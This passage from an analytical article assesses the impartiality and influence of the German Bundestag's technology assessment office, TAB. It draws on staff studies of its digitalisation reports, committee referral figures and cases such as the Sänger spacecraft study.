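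## How impartial and how useful the advice has been

The argument for TAB's design is that members of parliament will find the answers relevant to their work because they choose the questions, and will trust the answers because nobody may instruct the scientists who provide them. A further argument is that no parliamentary group can dismiss the finished report as the other side's paper, because all of them accept it by consensus, so debate can start from shared facts. The sponsors of a 2010 motion in the Bundestag were more modest, expecting the groups to keep judging issues differently but with TAB's studies as a factual basis. They also saw TAB's closeness to everyday politics as an advantage, because it helped the staff write advice that suited its readers.

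Each part of this argument can fail. The choice of question can favour one answer. Even independent scientists have to decide which experts to hire and which values to apply. Parliamentary groups may accept a report without believing it, and even if they believe it, it may not change how they vote.

### Early doubts and other models

As early as 1992, Petermann headed his discussion of the new model "Institutionalisation achieved, TA dead?" and warned that technology assessment could decline into orthodox policy advice. The public would hardly take part, and outsiders had lost the seats that the 1986 model would have given them.

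He did not think this outcome was certain. He wrote that a scientific unit inside the Bundestag would not communicate better with members merely because it was in the same building, and that a joint body of members and experts might not have had better discussions. Success would depend on the quality of the studies and on whether members found them useful. Graf von Westphalen had criticised the model more harshly in 1990. Petermann called Westphalen's account detailed but strained, and complained that Westphalen did not even discuss whether TAB might do something new within the model.

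Other European parliaments have organised the work differently. The British parliament employs the staff of its Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, who write mainly short briefings. As employees, they can respond quickly but are less independent of parliament. In France, members of both chambers lead the studies themselves, so each study has a political sponsor from the start, but that sponsor belongs to a party. The Danish Board of Technology became known for consensus conferences, at which a panel of lay citizens questions experts and writes its own conclusions. Such a panel can show what lay people care about, which an expert report rarely does, but it is too small to represent the population.

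TAB knew about the Danish method of consensus conferences by December 1995, the date the Bundestag handbook gives for an issue of TAB's newsletter on the subject. But TAB's task is to advise parliament, and Petermann pointed out in TAB-Brief in 2009 that some other European offices also have an explicit mandate to stimulate public debate. He noted that TAB had presented some studies in public, for example on nanotechnology and biometrics, but he still listed a stronger role as a public forum among the tasks for the coming electoral term.

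### Thirty reports on digitalisation

The most detailed evidence on TAB's impartiality comes from its own staff. *Goodbye Expert-Based Policy Advice?* (Kehl, Albrecht and colleagues, 2021) examines how the office deals with values, combines different kinds of knowledge and involves people outside science. Kehl and colleagues studied 30 of the 47 TAB projects on digitalisation they counted, leaving out nine that were unfinished and eight that lacked a report or specially commissioned expert studies. The 30 projects were completed between 1995 and 2021 and ranged from multimedia to autonomous weapons. The researchers searched the reports, especially the summaries and conclusions, for relevant passages and interpreted them by hand.

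All 30 reports referred to norms or values. Social aims, such as equal access to digital services, appeared in 18 reports, economic aims in 17 and basic rights, above all privacy, in 14. Environmental aims appeared in only eight and political participation in seven. These references don't prove bias, since calling an effect good or bad requires some standard. Kehl and colleagues point out that most of these values are widely accepted and that many are part of the law. Parliament also has some control over the values because it sets the questions. When members ask about the energy consumption of computer networks, for example, they already assume that it matters.

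The reports were weaker on conflicts between values. In 22 of them TAB referred to more than one of the five kinds of value that the paper distinguished, but it discussed conflicts openly in only a handful, including the reports on care robots and autonomous weapons. When aims were controversial, TAB usually described the dispute without taking a side. The solutions it did propose were typically procedures, such as a public debate.

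TAB was less restrained in its policy options. It worded many of them as recommendations, writing that something "should be done" or "has to be done". Kehl and colleagues explain that an assessment can reveal a clear need for action when a technology threatens an accepted norm. If care robots endanger privacy, for instance, the law has to respond. This explanation is incomplete, because an accepted norm may show that parliament should act but doesn't settle which measure to take or what to give up for it.

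In 19 of the 30 projects, TAB commissioned expert reports on the existing rules to find conditions for success or options for action. Although its job is to look for the unintended consequences of technology, it usually left out what side effects an option might have, how far the option would achieve its aim and what disadvantages it would have for other policy fields.

Petermann's warning about public participation was largely right. TAB drew on the knowledge of interest groups and other affected people in almost half the projects, but only eight went beyond interviews, which were mostly with experts, and used workshops, focus groups or an online panel. The methods listed include no citizen panel of the Danish kind. In a 2020 study of surveillance technology, TAB acknowledged the public controversy but kept to empirical facts and scientific expertise, although people had protested against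 such systems, for example at railway stations. It used opinion surveys to find out how surveillance affects behaviour and paid little attention to what people thought of it.

TAB occasionally used participatory methods in its own studies. For a 2007 study of the internet in developing countries, it involved local people from four African countries through surveys, workshops and online forums. It later consulted an online panel of interest groups and others for studies of addictive media use and of citizens' participation in parliamentary work. According to Kehl and colleagues, such methods became more common after IZT joined in 2013. TAB also recommended participation to others. It called for a wide public debate in eight reports, but mostly did not explain how to hold one.

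Kehl and colleagues defend the cautious approach because TAB has to serve every parliamentary group and would lose credibility if it campaigned for a goal, as some sustainability institutes openly do. They contrast TAB with the German government's advisory councils on global change and on the environment, which also rely on experts but give more weight to environmental aims. In their view, TAB's distance allows it to check the findings of more committed researchers and bring them into parliament, and the consensus rule keeps it within a framework of values that all the groups share. But they doubt that TAB can always avoid taking a clear position on values. If distrust of science keeps growing, it may have to defend democratic values more openly, hold more public dialogue and compare alternative policies more closely.

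Because TAB's own staff published the study, its critical findings are more credible and its defence of TAB is less so. The staff examined reports but not their effects, and did not ask members of parliament for their views. Nothing in their data supports their statement that TAB has maintained its reputation as a trustworthy adviser. They also left out literature surveys and short overviews, so their results may not apply to TAB's newer short studies.

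### Contested subjects

Petermann regarded genetic engineering in agriculture as a particularly hard test of impartiality. TAB had written several reports on it by 2009. He says that their findings often did not fit the positions of the parliamentary groups, but that members received all the reports well and almost all led to recommended decisions. In one project, TAB deliberately widened the question of how genetic engineering affects biological diversity to include how society could preserve that diversity, with or without genetic engineering. This gave both supporters and opponents of the technology a reason to read the report, though it probably made a plain verdict less likely.

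In the same article in TAB-Brief, Petermann admits that balance is hard to achieve. On genetic engineering and nuclear fusion, TAB had difficulty finding experts who knew the field and had no stake in it. Lack of time and money forced it to simplify environmental assessments, interview fewer interest groups and compare fewer countries. Such choices can bias a report even if nobody has instructed the scientists.

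Petermann had been more pessimistic about the readers in 2000. He wrote that each group judges a report from its own party's point of view. When one group uses a report to support its position in debate, the other side always begins to doubt that TAB is balanced. In his experience, a report could lose trust as soon as somebody used it, whereas the argument for the model is that a report everyone has accepted should calm the debate. Formal acceptance offers little protection, since the committee can accept a report without agreeing with it.

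### Discussion and influence

In a review of its first seven years, TAB (1997) said the main criterion for a technology assessment's success is how much it is used. It distinguished "instrumental" use, when findings directly shape a decision, from "conceptual" use, when they change how politicians see a problem. It expected conceptual use to be more common and often delayed. This is a sensible description of how advice works, but it makes failure almost impossible to prove, because a report that has changed nothing so far may still have an effect later.

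Discussion is easier to count. The Bundestag's handbook records which committees took the lead on TAB reports.

| Period | Referrals listed | Led by research committee | Led by economics committee | Led by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–2009 | 53 | 26 | 3 | 24 |
| 2010–2016 | 24 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| 2017–March 2022 | 13 | 5 | 1 | 7 |

The research committee's share fell from about half to about a third, and then rose slightly. The fall may be smaller than it looks, because the figures for 1991 to 2009 cover only the most important committees. Still, the reports reached members outside the committee that had ordered them. Twenty-two committees, including those for sport and the budget, dealt with at least one report between 2010 and 2016.

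The counts do not show what members did with the reports, because a committee that only took note of a report counts the same as one that drafted a decision. TAB acknowledged in its 1997 review that the committees consulted alongside the lead committee often only took note, and that first debates in the full house were often a formality. TAB had completed 13 full projects when the research committee extended its contract that year, and the committee gave three examples of studies that had led to joint recommendations or decisions.

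The best-documented of the three is the study of Sänger, a planned reusable two-stage spacecraft that would take off and land horizontally. The government had built its hypersonic flight research programme around this design and had to decide how to continue it. TAB argued that an operational system would make sense only if Germany wanted a much larger role in space, and advised parliament to decide that first. It also set out three ways to continue the programme. Under the third, the government would reduce the work specific to Sänger, study key technologies that other designs could also use, compare the designs and seek more international partners.

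In January 1993 the research committee unanimously recommended this third option, and in March the full Bundestag adopted it by a large majority. Nearly four years later, the TA rapporteurs asked the research ministry what had happened. The ministry replied that it had redirected the research from 1993 in line with the Bundestag's decisions and TAB's results, and had reduced the specific work on Sänger. The ministry was reporting on its own compliance, and it might have cut the project anyway. Still, parliament chose one of TAB's options by name and checked that the government had carried it out. A small advisory office can hardly expect stronger evidence of its influence.

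Partly because of the results of TAB's 1995 preliminary study of multimedia, all the parliamentary groups wanted a study commission on the subject. The Bundestag told the commission to take TAB's report into account, and TAB then dropped the main study it had planned.

The usefulness of TAB's work on electronic petitions is less clear. TAB produced three reports on petitions and online participation between 2008 and 2016, and it questioned petitioners and had users test the systems. Kehl and colleagues present this as active support for the Bundestag as it developed a new way for citizens to take part, but they don't name a decision that would have been different without TAB.

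TAB's profile of AI dialogue systems had no visible effect on parliament's programme before ChatGPT made the subject famous. Nobody in parliament had requested the profile, so its lack of effect is weaker evidence than the neglect of a full study would be. It still fits Petermann's view in 2000 that politicians respond quickly to spectacular single issues, while complex subjects with long time horizons have difficulty getting attention.

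### Praise, reviews and the missing evaluation

Members of all parties have praised TAB at its anniversaries. In 2000 the Greens' rapporteur called it indispensable, and the research committee's chair, from the FDP, called it a success story. Ulla Burchardt of the SPD raised the prospect of a separate committee for technology assessment, which the Bundestag has never created. In its 2010 review (printed paper 17/3010), the research committee concluded that funding TAB was "a worthwhile investment". The full Bundestag marked the twentieth anniversary with a debate late in the evening. But members did not agree on every proposal about TAB. In November 2010 the committee recommended that the Bundestag reject a motion on the office (printed paper 17/3414) (Feist, Röspel and colleagues 2010).

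The unanimous contract awards of 2018 and 2023 show that the Bundestag was satisfied with the advice. They are better evidence than anniversary speeches because members had other applicants to choose from, but they do not show how often a report changed a decision.

TAB wrote in 1997 that only an independent body could systematically evaluate its communication with parliament, and that the research committee was aiming for such an evaluation in the next few years. But the committee wrote the 2002 and 2010 reviews itself, and in the 2002 review the rapporteurs told the Bundestag that they could not give a full picture of TAB's use and effect. No outside evaluation appears to have followed. In November 2026 ITAS announced a publication called *Wissenschaftliche Politikberatung in Krisenzeiten* ("Scientific Policy Advice in Times of Crisis"), but ITAS runs TAB, so it is not an outside evaluator.

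It is also hard to tell how well the consensus rule works in the present Bundestag. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) entered parliament in 2017 and has been the largest opposition group since 2025. Like every other group, it can block a study. There is no public sign of a breakdown. Both contract awards came after the AfD entered parliament, and the research committee agreed on a new programme in June 2026. But any strain would show mainly in the proposals that failed. Without a record of the rapporteurs' discussions, it is impossible to tell which proposals they dropped for lack of staff and money and which they dropped because one group objected.
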